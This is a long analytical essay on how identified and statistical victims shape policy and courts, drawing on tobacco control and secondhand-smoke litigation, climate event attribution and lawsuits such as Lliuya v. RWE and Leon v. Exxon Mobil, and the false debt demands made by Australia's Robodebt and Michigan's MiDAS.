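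Famous rescues can cost less per life saved than people might expect. In 2010, Chile spent about $20 million to free 33 miners trapped underground for 69 days, or roughly $600,000 per man. That is far below the American or British value of a statistical life, although Chile was a poorer country. The government began searching before anyone knew whether the men were alive, so the expected cost of saving each man was higher at first. Even so, an official with no feelings about the miners might have approved the rescue.

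Kidney dialysis is the usual American example of a costly rescue. In 1971 a patient named Shep Glazer received dialysis in front of a congressional committee, and the next year Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with kidney failure. A 2009 study by Chris Lee and colleagues put the average cost of dialysis at about $129,000 per QALY. That is well above what NICE normally pays, but below the $355,000 a year implied by road safety rules if their $14.2 million value for a life is spread over forty remaining years.

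Trapped miners and dialysis patients are identified, but they also face almost certain death within days or weeks, and a known treatment or rescue could save them. Their risk is concentrated too, which some philosophers think gives them a stronger moral claim. Any of these features could explain the spending. Oregon and NICE both gave priority to severe illness when no patient had been identified, which helps to separate the effect of severity from that of identity. Coast guards likewise buy helicopters before they know whom they will rescue. Severity, urgency and a good chance of success therefore seem to explain much of what looks like a preference for identified victims, but these records cannot rule out some additional effect of identity.

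Public spending decisions involve much more money than the experiments on giving, and their effects last for years. When the money runs out, somebody goes without care. Officials also publish their reasons, which critics can test. NICE has to consider both the patients who would benefit from a treatment and those who would go without care if it were funded, whereas a donor in a laboratory can ignore the unnamed children in the other letter.

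But spending on rescues and spending on prevention can differ for many reasons. Drug companies lobby for treatments, and laws such as the Clean Air Act restrict how far regulators may consider costs. Patients pay for some rescues through insurance, while electricity customers pay for cleaner power plants through their bills. Governments may have adopted the cheap preventive measures long ago, leaving only expensive ones for new analyses. Spending that follows a patient's campaign might also have happened without it.

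The breast cancer drug Herceptin shows how hard the last problem is. In 2005 the local health authority in Swindon refused to fund it for Ann Marie Rogers, who had early-stage disease, for which the drug was not yet licensed. Rogers sued and won on appeal in April 2006, amid heavy press coverage of several women in the same position. NICE recommended the drug for early breast cancer that August, estimating its cost at about £18,000 per QALY, which was within its usual range. The publicity may therefore have got the drug to patients sooner, but they would probably have received it anyway.

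## Tobacco control: from disease rates to personal testimony

Tobacco control provides a much longer record than the Herceptin case of what publicity about particular patients can achieve. Researchers first saw the deaths caused by cigarettes only as differences in death rates between groups, and governments acted on those differences for years before campaigns prominently featured individual victims.

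### From hospital patients to a national warning

In 1950, British and American researchers published large case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals and 649 men with other illnesses. Only two of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the others.

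Such studies depend on what sick people remember. Cohort studies avoid this by recording people's habits first and then tracking who dies. In the 1950s the American researchers Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months, while Doll and Hill followed British doctors. Both teams found that smokers died of lung cancer at many times the rate of nonsmokers.

The US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, reported on January 11, 1964, that smoking caused lung cancer. Warnings on cigarette packs followed in 1966, and a ban on television and radio advertising in 1971. Within a decade of the report, smoking was declining slowly but steadily (Sheridan, 2014, *Smokers scarce in America, 50 yrs after health warning*).

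The table shows the share of American adults who smoked at about the time of each event. The 2025 figure comes from Ms. Magazine's *Making Americans Smokers Again* (2026), and the others from federal surveys.

| Year | Event | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report on smoking | 42% |
| 1981 | Study of smokers' wives in Japan | 33% |
| 1986 | Surgeon General's report on involuntary smoking | 30% |
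| 1990 | Smoking ban on most domestic flights | 26% |
| 1997 | Settlement of the flight attendants' lawsuit | 25% |
| 2012 | Start of the Tips From Former Smokers campaign | 18% |
| 2025 | Tips goes off the air | 9% |

### Other people's smoke

Most of the victims in the early studies were smokers, and tobacco companies argued that they had accepted the risk. That argument does not apply to people who breathe someone else's smoke. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published some of the first evidence that secondhand smoke could also kill.

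In *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, Hirayama followed 91,540 non-smoking married women for 14 years, during which 174 died of lung cancer. Compared with women whose husbands smoked rarely or never, the lung cancer death rate was 1.61 times as high among wives of former or moderate smokers and 2.08 times as high among wives of men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day. If all the women had died at the lowest of the three rates, there would have been about 62 fewer deaths, but nobody could identify which of the women who died would have been spared.

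Smokers' wives did not die more often of stomach or cervical cancer, as they might have if poverty or worse health in other ways explained their higher death rate from lung cancer. Their husbands' drinking made no clear difference to their risk of lung cancer. The risk was highest among women whose husbands smoked most, as we would expect if the smoke was the cause.

The tobacco industry attacked the study in advertisements that reached an estimated 80% of Americans, according to Ong and Glantz in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*. They cite internal documents in which the industry's scientists concluded that Hirayama was right. *Passive smoking*, a 1986 editorial, gave a legitimate reason for caution. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so if a few of the wives secretly smoked or had smoked in the past, a study would exaggerate the danger. The editorial found the evidence as a whole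 consistent with a 20% to 50% increase in risk, less than Hirayama's estimates.

By 1986 there were 13 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer. That year the Surgeon General concluded that involuntary smoking causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers. Later research supported this conclusion, but it also supported the editorial's smaller estimates. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997) combined 37 studies of women and found a relative risk of 1.24.

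Efforts to restrict indoor smoking began before Hirayama's finding. Minnesota restricted smoking in public places in 1975, when most people regarded the smoke as a nuisance, and campaigners for nonsmokers' rights were already organizing in California. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, therefore give the finding too much credit when they call it the origin of the worldwide spread of indoor smoking bans. But evidence of cancer did give campaigners a much stronger argument, especially about workplaces. California banned smoking in most restaurants in 1995 and in bars in 1998, and Ireland banned it in nearly all enclosed workplaces, including pubs, in 2004.

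These bans appealed to people who thought adults should be free to harm themselves but not their co-workers. Campaigners could also point to children, since the Environmental Protection Agency had linked secondhand smoke to bronchitis and pneumonia in the very young. The bans' political appeal did not come from the number of deaths. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking killed about 480,000 Americans a year, only about 41,000 of them through secondhand smoke.

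A victim who did not choose the risk may still be anonymous. The 62 women in Hirayama's figures were as blameless as any waitress whose name and photograph were made public. Secondhand smoke could therefore have changed the politics of tobacco even if no victim had ever come forward. Because the best-known victims were both blameless and identified, it is hard to tell which quality moved people.

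### The flight attendants' lawsuit

Norma Broin, an American Airlines flight attendant, learned in 1989 that she had lung cancer. She was a Mormon who had never smoked, and she concluded that 13 years in smoky cabins must have caused the cancer. In 1991 she became the lead plaintiff in *Broin v. Philip Morris*, a class action on behalf of up to 60,000 nonsmoking flight attendants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Secondhand Smoke Goes on Trial* reported in 1997 that her lawyer had told the jury the attendants chose not to smoke but had to breathe. Until then the industry had lost only one of about 20 cases brought by smokers and had paid no damages.

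Ruling out active smoking does not prove that secondhand smoke caused a tumor. In Hirayama's study, 32 of the women who died of lung cancer had husbands who smoked rarely or never, although some of these women must have breathed smoke elsewhere. The tobacco companies' lawyers argued that a flight attendant's exposure was equivalent to smoking about five cigarettes a year.

The jury never decided whether smoke had caused Broin's cancer. The court had split the case into two stages. The first covered whether secondhand smoke can cause disease and how the companies had behaved, and the second was to cover the individual claims. Tobacco lawyers tried to keep Broin off the witness stand, and the judge allowed her to say little about her illness, according to Media Awareness Project's *Flight attendant takes stand in landmark Fla tobacco trial*.

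The companies settled in October 1997, partway through presenting their defense, and agreed to pay $300 million for a research foundation and $49 million for the attendants' lawyers and costs. The attendants received no money but could now sue individually on better terms. As the Florida Third District Court of Appeal explained in *Philip Morris Inc. v. French* (2004), for five diseases the companies would have to disprove general causation, meaning that secondhand smoke can cause the disease. Each attendant still had to prove specific causation, meaning that it had caused her disease.

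Lynn French, who had worked for the airline TWA since 1976, sued tobacco companies over her chronic sinusitis. Her doctor testified that smoke had damaged the lining of her sinuses and was the main cause of her condition. The companies' experts blamed allergies and scarring from an operation in 1989. The doctor did not need to know how much smoke she had breathed, and the appeal court accepted his method of comparing possible causes and judging which best explained the illness. The jury awarded her $5.5 million. The trial judge cut this to $500,000 because she thought hostility toward the companies had affected the amount.

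French's case shows how a plaintiff can turn evidence about a group into a finding about one person. Under the settlement, she did not have to prove that secondhand smoke could cause sinusitis, and she relied on a doctor's judgment that it had caused hers. An epidemiologist with the same facts might not have been confident about the cause. More than 3,000 other flight attendants sued, and *Certain Litigation Matters* (2025), a filing by Philip Morris USA's parent company, Altria, still listed the litigation 28 years after the settlement.

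The lawsuit also did not produce the main airline bans. The government had required separate smoking sections in the early 1970s, banned smoking on domestic flights of two hours or less in 1988, and extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1990. In the settlement, the companies promised to support a ban on international flights, which Congress later passed. But The Minnesota Daily reported that four-fifths of flights between the US and other countries were already smoke-free in the summer before the trial. Flight attendants had influenced the earlier rules by lobbying. Patricia Young, who worked with Broin on the lawsuit, had been campaigning against smoke in cabins since the late 1960s.

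The lawsuit may have had more influence through the testimony of tobacco executives than through Broin's. Her lawyer questioned several of the executives under oath in 1993, and one said he did not believe that secondhand smoke caused cancer in nonsmokers. *Broin Trial History and Testimony Excerpts*, published by FAMRI, the foundation that the settlement created, credits this testimony with helping to inspire congressional hearings in 1994. The foundation has an interest in the story, but documents and testimony from other lawsuits also damaged the industry.

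### Heather Crowe

Heather Crowe was a 57-year-old Canadian waitress who learned in March 2002 that she had inoperable lung cancer. She had never smoked or lived with a smoker, but she had worked for 40 years in restaurants where customers smoked. Ontario's workers' compensation board accepted her claim that year. Lovell reports in *Canada* that she received C$40,000 and lived on C$220 a week.

Crowe had to show only that her cancer came from her work, not that her employer had done anything wrong. The evidence was her long exposure to smoke on the job, the lack of any at home, and the research on secondhand smoke. Lovell says that biopsies confirmed doctors' suspicions about the cause, but a biopsy that identifies the type of tumor cannot show that the smoke came from restaurant customers.

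*Exposure to environmental tobacco smoke (ETS) and risk of lung cancer*, a study from Montreal, cites an analysis of 22 studies in which exposure at work raised the odds of lung cancer by a factor of 1.24. Because lung cancer is rare in nonsmokers, this is close to the relative risk, so the attributable fraction is about 19%. On that figure alone, a court that required a probability above one-half would reject a typical exposed worker's claim. But Crowe had spent forty years in air she described as blue with smoke, which probably gave her a much higher risk than the average worker in those studies. The article also cites a large European study in which women exposed at work had about twice the usual risk. The board's decision was therefore reasonable, though nobody can be certain it was correct.

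A tobacco lobbyist told Crowe he had never seen a death certificate for anyone who had died from secondhand smoke. Crowe promised to have a copy of her own delivered to him. The lobbyist was demanding an identified victim, as the Texas Public Policy Foundation did over air pollution.

She spent much of her remaining time asking legislators across Canada to protect all workers, and she appeared in a national advertising campaign by the federal health department. Ontario's ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces took effect on May 31, 2006, a little over a week after she died. Campaigners understandably connect the two, though Ottawa, where she had worked for 15 years, had already banned smoking in restaurants by the time the board accepted her claim. Her claim also put financial pressure on employers. *Where there's smoke, there's liability*, a December 2002 note from the law firm Emond Harnden,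 warned employers that they could expect to pay for similar cases.

A health care aide in an Ontario nursing home had won compensation for harm from secondhand smoke in 2001, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association (2004). The aide did not have cancer and never became well known. An accepted claim was evidently not enough to make someone the face of a campaign. Crowe also had a fatal illness and a job that everyone understood, and she was willing to spend her last years in the public eye.

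### Tips From Former Smokers

In March 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began Tips From Former Smokers, its first national campaign of paid antismoking advertisements. The advertisements showed real people living with the consequences of smoking, such as amputations and holes in their throats, and told viewers where to get help. These people had smoked, so the campaign did not depend on their being blameless, which had made Crowe and Broin effective.

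*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compared smokers in television markets that received different amounts of the campaign's advertising. The study combined advertising records with 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers and adjusted for age, income, health and other factors. An average amount of advertising was associated with a 3.9-percentage-point rise in the share of smokers who tried to quit in a three-month period. Without the campaign, that share would have been about 32.5%.

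Applied to all American smokers, this came to 16.4 million additional quit attempts from 2012 to 2018. The researchers estimated that 7.2% of these people stayed off cigarettes for six months and that 15.3% of those relapsed in the following year:

16.4 million × 0.072 × 0.847 ≈ 1 million.

The final figure is less certain than the number of attempts, because nobody can identify the smokers who tried to quit because of the advertisements. The researchers had to infer how often those attempts succeeded, and smokers' reports of their own quitting may be wrong. Most of the team worked for the CDC office that ran the campaign or for its research contractor. However, a randomized trial by Tim McAfee and colleagues supports the central finding. In 2013, 38.9% of smokers in markets that received extra advertising tried to quit, compared with 34.9% in other markets.

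The campaign was very cheap for what it seems to have achieved. The health economist Xin Xu and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the first year's advertising cost about $48 million, or $393 for each year of life saved. If only a tenth as many people had quit as estimated, the cost would still have been under $4,000 per year of life saved. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. CDC Programs*, the campaign prevented an estimated 129,100 deaths and saved $7.3 billion in health care costs.

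The evaluations compared more of these advertisements with fewer or none, so they don't show that personal stories work better than statistics. Advertisements built around death rates might have done as well for the same money. Telling viewers how to get help may also have made a difference. CBS News reported that calls to the national quitline rose quickly when the advertisements ran and fell when they stopped.

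The campaign went off the air in September 2025 and had not returned by July 2026. In April 2025, the Trump administration had laid off the staff of the CDC's smoking office and told states that their annual tobacco control funding would not arrive. Congress later restored some of that money, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and approved level funding for the CDC's tobacco program in fiscal year 2026. The smoking rate was a record low of 9% in 2025, but the campaign aired for part of that year, and any effect of ending it will take longer to appear.

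### Whether testimony drove the decline

The share of American adults who smoked had fallen from 42% to 33% before Hirayama published his study, and to 18% before Tips began. About three-quarters of the fall between 1964 and 2025 came before the campaign. Cigarette consumption also fell before the campaign, from 4,345 cigarettes per person in 1963 to 2,261 in 1998, according to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health* (1999).

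Even while Tips was running, it explained only a small part of the decline in smoking. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation*, an earlier evaluation, estimated that the number of smokers fell from about 43.5 million in 2012 to 37.8 million in 2015. It attributed about 522,000 lasting quits to the campaign in those years, equal to about 9% of the decline. The rest reflects other people quitting, older smokers dying and fewer young people starting.

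A CDC review reprinted by CancerNetwork lists other causes, including scientific evidence, publicity about that evidence, campaigns for nonsmokers' rights, advertising restrictions and bans on smoking in public places. Cigarettes also became much more expensive. Manufacturers raised prices sharply after a 1998 settlement with the states, and Congress increased the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in 2009. In recent years many smokers have switched to e-cigarettes. These changes overlapped, so national smoking rates cannot show how much each one contributed.

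Antismoking messages also used personal testimony before Tips. In 1968 the actor William Talman, who was dying of lung cancer, filmed one for American television. A few such messages could have contributed to the early decline. But other countries also saw large declines. Smoking among Japanese men fell from 84% in 1966 to under 30% in 2017, according to Akiba and Kinjo, and neither Broin's lawsuit nor Tips can have contributed much to that decline.

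Testimony more plausibly influenced particular laws than smoking as a whole. Crowe may have brought Ontario's ban forward or made it harder for legislators to exempt bars. Testing this would require comparing Ontario with similar provinces where she had not campaigned, but she campaigned across the country while many governments were already considering bans. Her influence also depended on earlier research. A waitress with the same tumor in 1975 could not have pointed to any study of smokers' wives, and her doctors would probably have told her that nobody knew the cause.

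## Climate change: attribution studies and named plaintiffs

Epidemiologists showed that cigarettes kill by comparing smokers with nonsmokers. Climate scientists have no Earth without greenhouse gas emissions to compare with ours, so they calculate what the weather would have been without those emissions. Over the past two decades, their methods have become good enough for people to rely on in lawsuits. But courts usually want to hear from a particular person whom a government or company has harmed, and scientists cannot identify such a person from these calculations.

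### How event attribution works

Event attribution estimates how much human-caused warming changed the likelihood or strength of a particular heatwave, flood or storm. Researchers first define the event, which for a heatwave means choosing a region, a number of days and a measure such as average temperature. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate the chance of heat at least that extreme in today's climate and in a climate without human-caused warming. The probability ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

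Suppose that a city's chance of a certain kind of heatwave has risen from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 20. The probability ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. It takes the place of the relative risk in the earlier pollutant example, so the attributable fraction is

(5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, or 80%.

In a century of today's climate, the city would expect five such heatwaves instead of one, and nobody can say which of the five would have happened without warming. If one of them kills 200 people, the 80% describes the weather and is the same for everyone who died. It does not mean that warming killed 160 of them and that the other 40 would have died anyway.

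The change in a heatwave's likelihood may not show what share of its deaths warming caused. Suppose a heatwave killed 200 people, and the same weather without human warming would have been 1.5°C cooler and killed 120. By this comparison, warming caused 80 of the 200 deaths, or 40%, although it made heat that extreme five times as likely.

The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest shows how uncertain the ratio can be. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimated that climate change made the American part of the heatwave 3.1°C hotter (95% confidence interval 1.4°C to 5.1°C). Their central estimate was that climate change made it more than 10,000 times as likely, but the ratio could have been as low as seven. The attributable fraction varies much less, from more than 99.99% at the central estimate to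 about 86% at a ratio of seven.

### From hot weather to deaths

In September 2025, before death records were available, researchers in London estimated how many people heat had killed that summer in 854 European cities. According to the Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025), they used each city's usual death rate and earlier findings about how deaths there rise with temperature. They calculated the expected deaths at the summer's actual temperatures and at the lower temperatures of a world without human-caused warming. The difference was 16,469 deaths (95% confidence interval 15,013 to 17,864), or 68% of the roughly 24,400 deaths from heat, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's summary, *Climate change-driven summer heat caused 16,500 additional deaths across Europe, study estimates* (2025).

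Insurance Journal's *Climate Change Led to At Least 16,500 Heat Deaths in Europe* (2025) quoted Friederike Otto, one of the researchers, as saying that the numbers "represent real people who have lost their lives". The researchers' report describes them as expected deaths, not actual outcomes. If the estimate is about right, the people are real, but nobody has a list of them. Harvey (2025), in *Climate change boosted summer heat that killed thousands in Europe*, wrote that about 68% of the dead would still be alive without climate change. The study did not estimate how much longer they would have lived, and 85% were at least 65. Most people who die from heat do so at home or in a hospital, often from heart or lung disease, and their death certificates rarely mention heat, so many families have no reason to suspect it.

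The summer of 2026 was deadlier. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) estimates that heat killed 50,391 people in the same cities and attributes 32,619 of those deaths, or 65%, to human-caused warming. During the most intense heat, from June 17 to July 1, the share was 57%, because those weeks would have been dangerously hot even in a preindustrial climate. Warming can therefore make extreme heat many times more likely but account for a relatively low share of the deaths. Without climate change, the 2021 heat dome might have been almost impossible at its actual temperature, but some of the people it killed would probably have died even if it had been two or three degrees cooler.

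### From emissions to companies

Event attribution links extreme weather to warming in general, but a plaintiff has to sue a specific defendant. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, traced economic losses to individual fossil fuel producers. They used a simple climate model to calculate how much cooler the planet would be without one company's emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned. They then estimated how much cooler the five hottest days of each year would have been in each region. Finally, they converted that difference into lost income, using the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth.

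By this method, Chevron caused about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of global warming by 2020. The resulting heat cost the world $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The 111 producers in the study together caused losses of $28 trillion. These figures cover income and exclude both deaths and the benefits of the energy from the fuel.

Chevron's $1.98 trillion comes to about $10 a year for each person alive during those three decades. Tropical regions lost much more than cool ones, but the harm is still diffuse. Estimates for a single event are less certain. Chevron's share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave was estimated at $2.8 billion, with a range from a $1 billion gain to a $7.7 billion loss. The result also depends on when the count begins, which is not a scientific question. A producer of 5% of all emissions is responsible for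 $4.2 trillion in losses counting from 1850, but $2.5 trillion counting from 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change.

Quilcaille and colleagues analyzed 213 heatwaves that occurred between 2000 and 2023 and calculated how much 180 fossil fuel and cement producers had contributed to each. Together, the producers accounted for about half of global warming. Even the smallest had emitted enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely as in the preindustrial climate. For Saudi Aramco, the number was 51, although Carbon Brief notes that its emissions made the heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

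Both results can be true because the old climate could barely produce some of these temperatures. Slight warming can make such temperatures many times more likely while leaving them unlikely. For example, a chance of 1 in 100 million that grows 10,000-fold is still 1 in 10,000.

Judges commonly ask whether the plaintiff would have escaped injury "but for" the defendant's conduct. For a heat death, that means asking whether the defendant's few hundredths of a degree of warming killed someone, which no doctor could establish. Every producer could truthfully say that the victim would probably have died anyway without its emissions, even if the victim would have survived without the producers' combined emissions. One solution is to make each company pay in proportion to its contribution. Callahan and Mankin describe an early version of this idea, in which warming that triples the risk of a flood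 makes emitters liable for two-thirds of the damage. They add that courts may be reluctant to accept it in place of the usual test.

### Four cases

The table summarizes four well-known lawsuits, two against governments and two against companies.

| Case | Plaintiffs | Causal claim | Ruling | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* | An association of more than 2,000 older women, and four individual women | Weak Swiss climate policy exposed older women to more dangerous heat | European Court of Human Rights ruled for the association in April 2024 | Final |
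| *Held v. Montana* | 16 children and young people | State support for fossil fuels added to the warming that was harming them | Montana Supreme Court ruled for them in December 2024 | Final, but legislators have since changed the law at issue |
| *Lliuya v. RWE* | Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide | A German power company's emissions helped to melt a glacier above his city, raising the risk of a flood | German appeal court ruled against him in May 2025 | Final |
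| *Leon v. Exxon Mobil* | Misti Leon, whose mother Juliana died in the 2021 heat dome | Oil companies' deception delayed action that would have made the heat less extreme | Washington state judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 | Preparing for trial |

Lliuya asked RWE to pay about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of protecting the city of Huaraz from flooding, because he estimated that the company had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial emissions. The court accepted that a large emitter could be liable for such a danger, even on another continent. But it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, which it considered too low to hold RWE liable.

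Lliuya was an identifiable plaintiff, but he sued over a statistical risk. If 1,000 houses each faced the same 1% risk, about ten would be expected to flood, most likely all in one disaster, but each owner would lose in court for the same reason Lliuya did. A judge who considers one house at a time may never consider the combined risk, which would worry a city engineer.

Leon's complaint is about a death that has already happened. On June 28, 2021, her mother was driving home from a doctor's appointment in Seattle on the third day in a row above 100°F. Someone later found her unresponsive in her parked car with the windows down, according to *Big Oil one step closer to facing trial for Washington woman’s death*, by the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports such lawsuits. The medical examiner attributed her death to hyperthermia, or overheating. Resilience's *Juliana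 Leon died in a climate-linked heat wave* (2026) reports that the heat dome killed an estimated 1,200 people in the region. The medical examiner's finding makes her easier to identify as a heat victim than most of the people in the European estimates.

The oil companies argued that state law cannot be used to collect damages for more than a century of global emissions, according to *Exxon, Shell Say Oil Cos. Can't Be Sued For Wash. Heat Death* (Riley, 2026). Judge Matthew Lapin disagreed. *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry* (Clark, 2026) quotes him as saying that the case is "about a single individual" and one weather event. Leon wants damages and a public education campaign, but Courthouse News reports that she is not asking the court to restrict the sale of fossil fuels. This narrower claim helped her distinguish her case from lawsuits by cities over the continuing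 effects of climate change.

According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge clarified in August that his ruling concerned whether the heat dome would have "occurred as it did", not whether any heat dome would have occurred. Leon therefore still needs evidence that her mother would have survived slightly cooler weather. She also has to link the extra heat to what the companies said and concealed. Attribution studies can estimate the effect of a company's emissions, but they cannot show how much less fuel people would have burned if the industry had been honest.

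The US Supreme Court could end the case before a jury considers any of this. In October 2026 it heard a similar lawsuit by Boulder, Colorado. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen others proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). A broad ruling that federal law blocks such claims would probably threaten Leon's too.

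### Why courts look for a distinct victim

A plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake that entitles them to bring a case. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer an injury of their own, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could help remedy it. Without such a rule, anyone who disliked a policy could ask judges to overturn it. Complaints that everybody shares can go to elected legislators instead.

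In principle, a plaintiff does not have to be the only victim or the worst affected. The Montana Supreme Court held that the young plaintiffs could sue even though climate change was harming many other people too. But the easiest way to show that an injury is personal is to show that it is worse than other people's. Lawyers therefore look for plaintiffs with asthma, a house below a glacial lake or, like Rikki Held, a family ranch damaged by drought and floods.

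The Swiss association limited its membership to older women because they are especially likely to die in heatwaves. A Swiss court nevertheless turned them away in 2018, finding that they were not affected more than the rest of the population. The European Court of Human Rights also turned away the four individual women, because none had shown both unusually intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. But it let the association sue without showing this for any particular member, in effect giving statistical victims a way to complain together because none could qualify alone.

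Climate lawsuits sometimes fail even when a court accepts that particular people have been harmed. In *Juliana v. United States* (unrelated to Juliana Leon), 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 over its support for fossil fuels. An appeal court accepted in 2020 that some of them had suffered injuries of their own, but it ruled that judges had no power to order the sweeping change in energy policy the plaintiffs wanted. The case ended in 2025.

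Harms that fall on everyone about equally are the least likely to produce a suitable plaintiff. If the same total cost of Chevron's emissions had been spread evenly, at $10 a year for every person on Earth, nobody's loss would stand out or be worth suing over alone.

### Effects on opinion and policy

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025). People who thought climate change had affected extreme weather in their country supported climate policies more strongly, while living in a place exposed to such weather generally made no difference. But the survey measured people's beliefs, not whether they had heard of an attribution study. People who already favor climate policy may also be quicker to blame climate change for a flood.

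In Hart's experiment, a description of general harm won more support for climate policy than a single case did, which counts against relying on one person's story. Charnysh, Kalow and colleagues (2026), in *Race, nationality, and partisanship shape U.S. public support for climate disaster aid*, showed 7,511 Americans a drawing of a family who had lost their home in a flood. Participants were less willing to support aid if the family lived in Brazil or South Africa than if it lived in the United States. Every participant saw a family, so the study cannot show whether a family wins more support than a statistic. It does suggest that a plaintiff like Lliuya might win less sympathy from Americans than one like Leon.

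Researchers and journalists are also trying to make the statistics more relevant to readers. The Urban Journalism Network's *The most dangerously hot summer that Europe has experienced* (2026) describes a project that gives reporters estimates of heat deaths in their own cities. This fits the finding by Choi and colleagues that environmental statistics affect attitudes more when they are local. Several European governments published estimates of deaths within weeks of the 2026 heatwaves, without waiting for an individual victim to become well known.

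Court victories have had mixed results. Two months after the Swiss women won, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. In 2025, the committee of European governments that oversees compliance with the court's rulings asked Switzerland for more information about how it had set its emissions targets. Montana's legislature responded to the state's defeat by rewriting its environmental review law.

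The case with the clearest effect on policy did not depend on a distinct victim. The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Netherlands on behalf of the public, joined by nearly 900 citizens. In 2015 a court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the early closure of a coal plant, the pandemic and a mild winter. Legislators can also act on statistics without a plaintiff. In 2024 Vermont passed a law requiring large fossil fuel producers to pay toward the state's costs from climate change, based on their emissions.

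### Whether selected cases distort priorities

People who sue over climate change are seldom those it harms most. Callahan and Mankin found the largest losses in the tropics, but noted that the cost of lawyers and experts can keep the poorest communities out of court. Disaster records have a similar bias, and a heatwave that nobody reports will not lead to an attribution study or a lawsuit. Of the 226 heatwaves in the disaster database that Quilcaille and colleagues used, only nine were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, although these regions are also prone to heatwaves.

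A focus on particular victims can also favor the wrong remedy. The cheapest way to protect Lliuya is to lower the lake above Huaraz, and air conditioning would do more for an 85-year-old in Zurich this summer than any cut in emissions. Both are worth doing, but neither protects people elsewhere from the next flood or heatwave. If Leon wins damages, they will go to one of the hundreds of families that lost someone in the heat dome.

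Supporters of these lawsuits can reply that one plaintiff's case can help many other people. The Montana ruling covers everyone in the state, not just plaintiffs with asthma or a ranch, and the Swiss judgment concerns the whole country's emissions. Lliuya's supporters cared far more about the principle than about the €17,000. A lawsuit also doesn't usually take money from other victims, whereas buying an expensive drug from a fixed health budget leaves less for other patients.

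The reply is convincing for cases that seek a general rule, but much less so for claims for damages. A verdict for Leon might encourage other families to sue, but only those with a similar medical finding, a lawyer and a court willing to hear them. Most of the people in the European estimates died without anyone recording heat as the cause, so their families could not bring a similar claim.

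## Automated government systems and the late recognition of their victims

In four recent scandals, public bodies demanded money from each victim by name: Australia's Robodebt program, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the British Post Office's use of the Horizon accounting system, and MiDAS, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud. These bodies could therefore identify the people they had harmed, whereas heat deaths often go unrecorded. Many victims still waited years for anyone in power to accept that the victims had done nothing wrong.

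### How each system produced false accusations

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and spent the second half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging showed her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000. Unless she could disprove this, the government would demand some of her benefits back.

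Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the settlement judgment by Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly $2,000 each on average. The program cost $971 million and saved $406 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

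Michigan made a similar mistake. Its automated system, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' records, sometimes after spreading a worker's pay evenly over three months. When the figures differed, the agency sent a questionnaire, which many people never saw, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. No human checked the results, and large penalties followed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The state then seized tax refunds and wages. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the state first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected between 2013 and 2015. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong.

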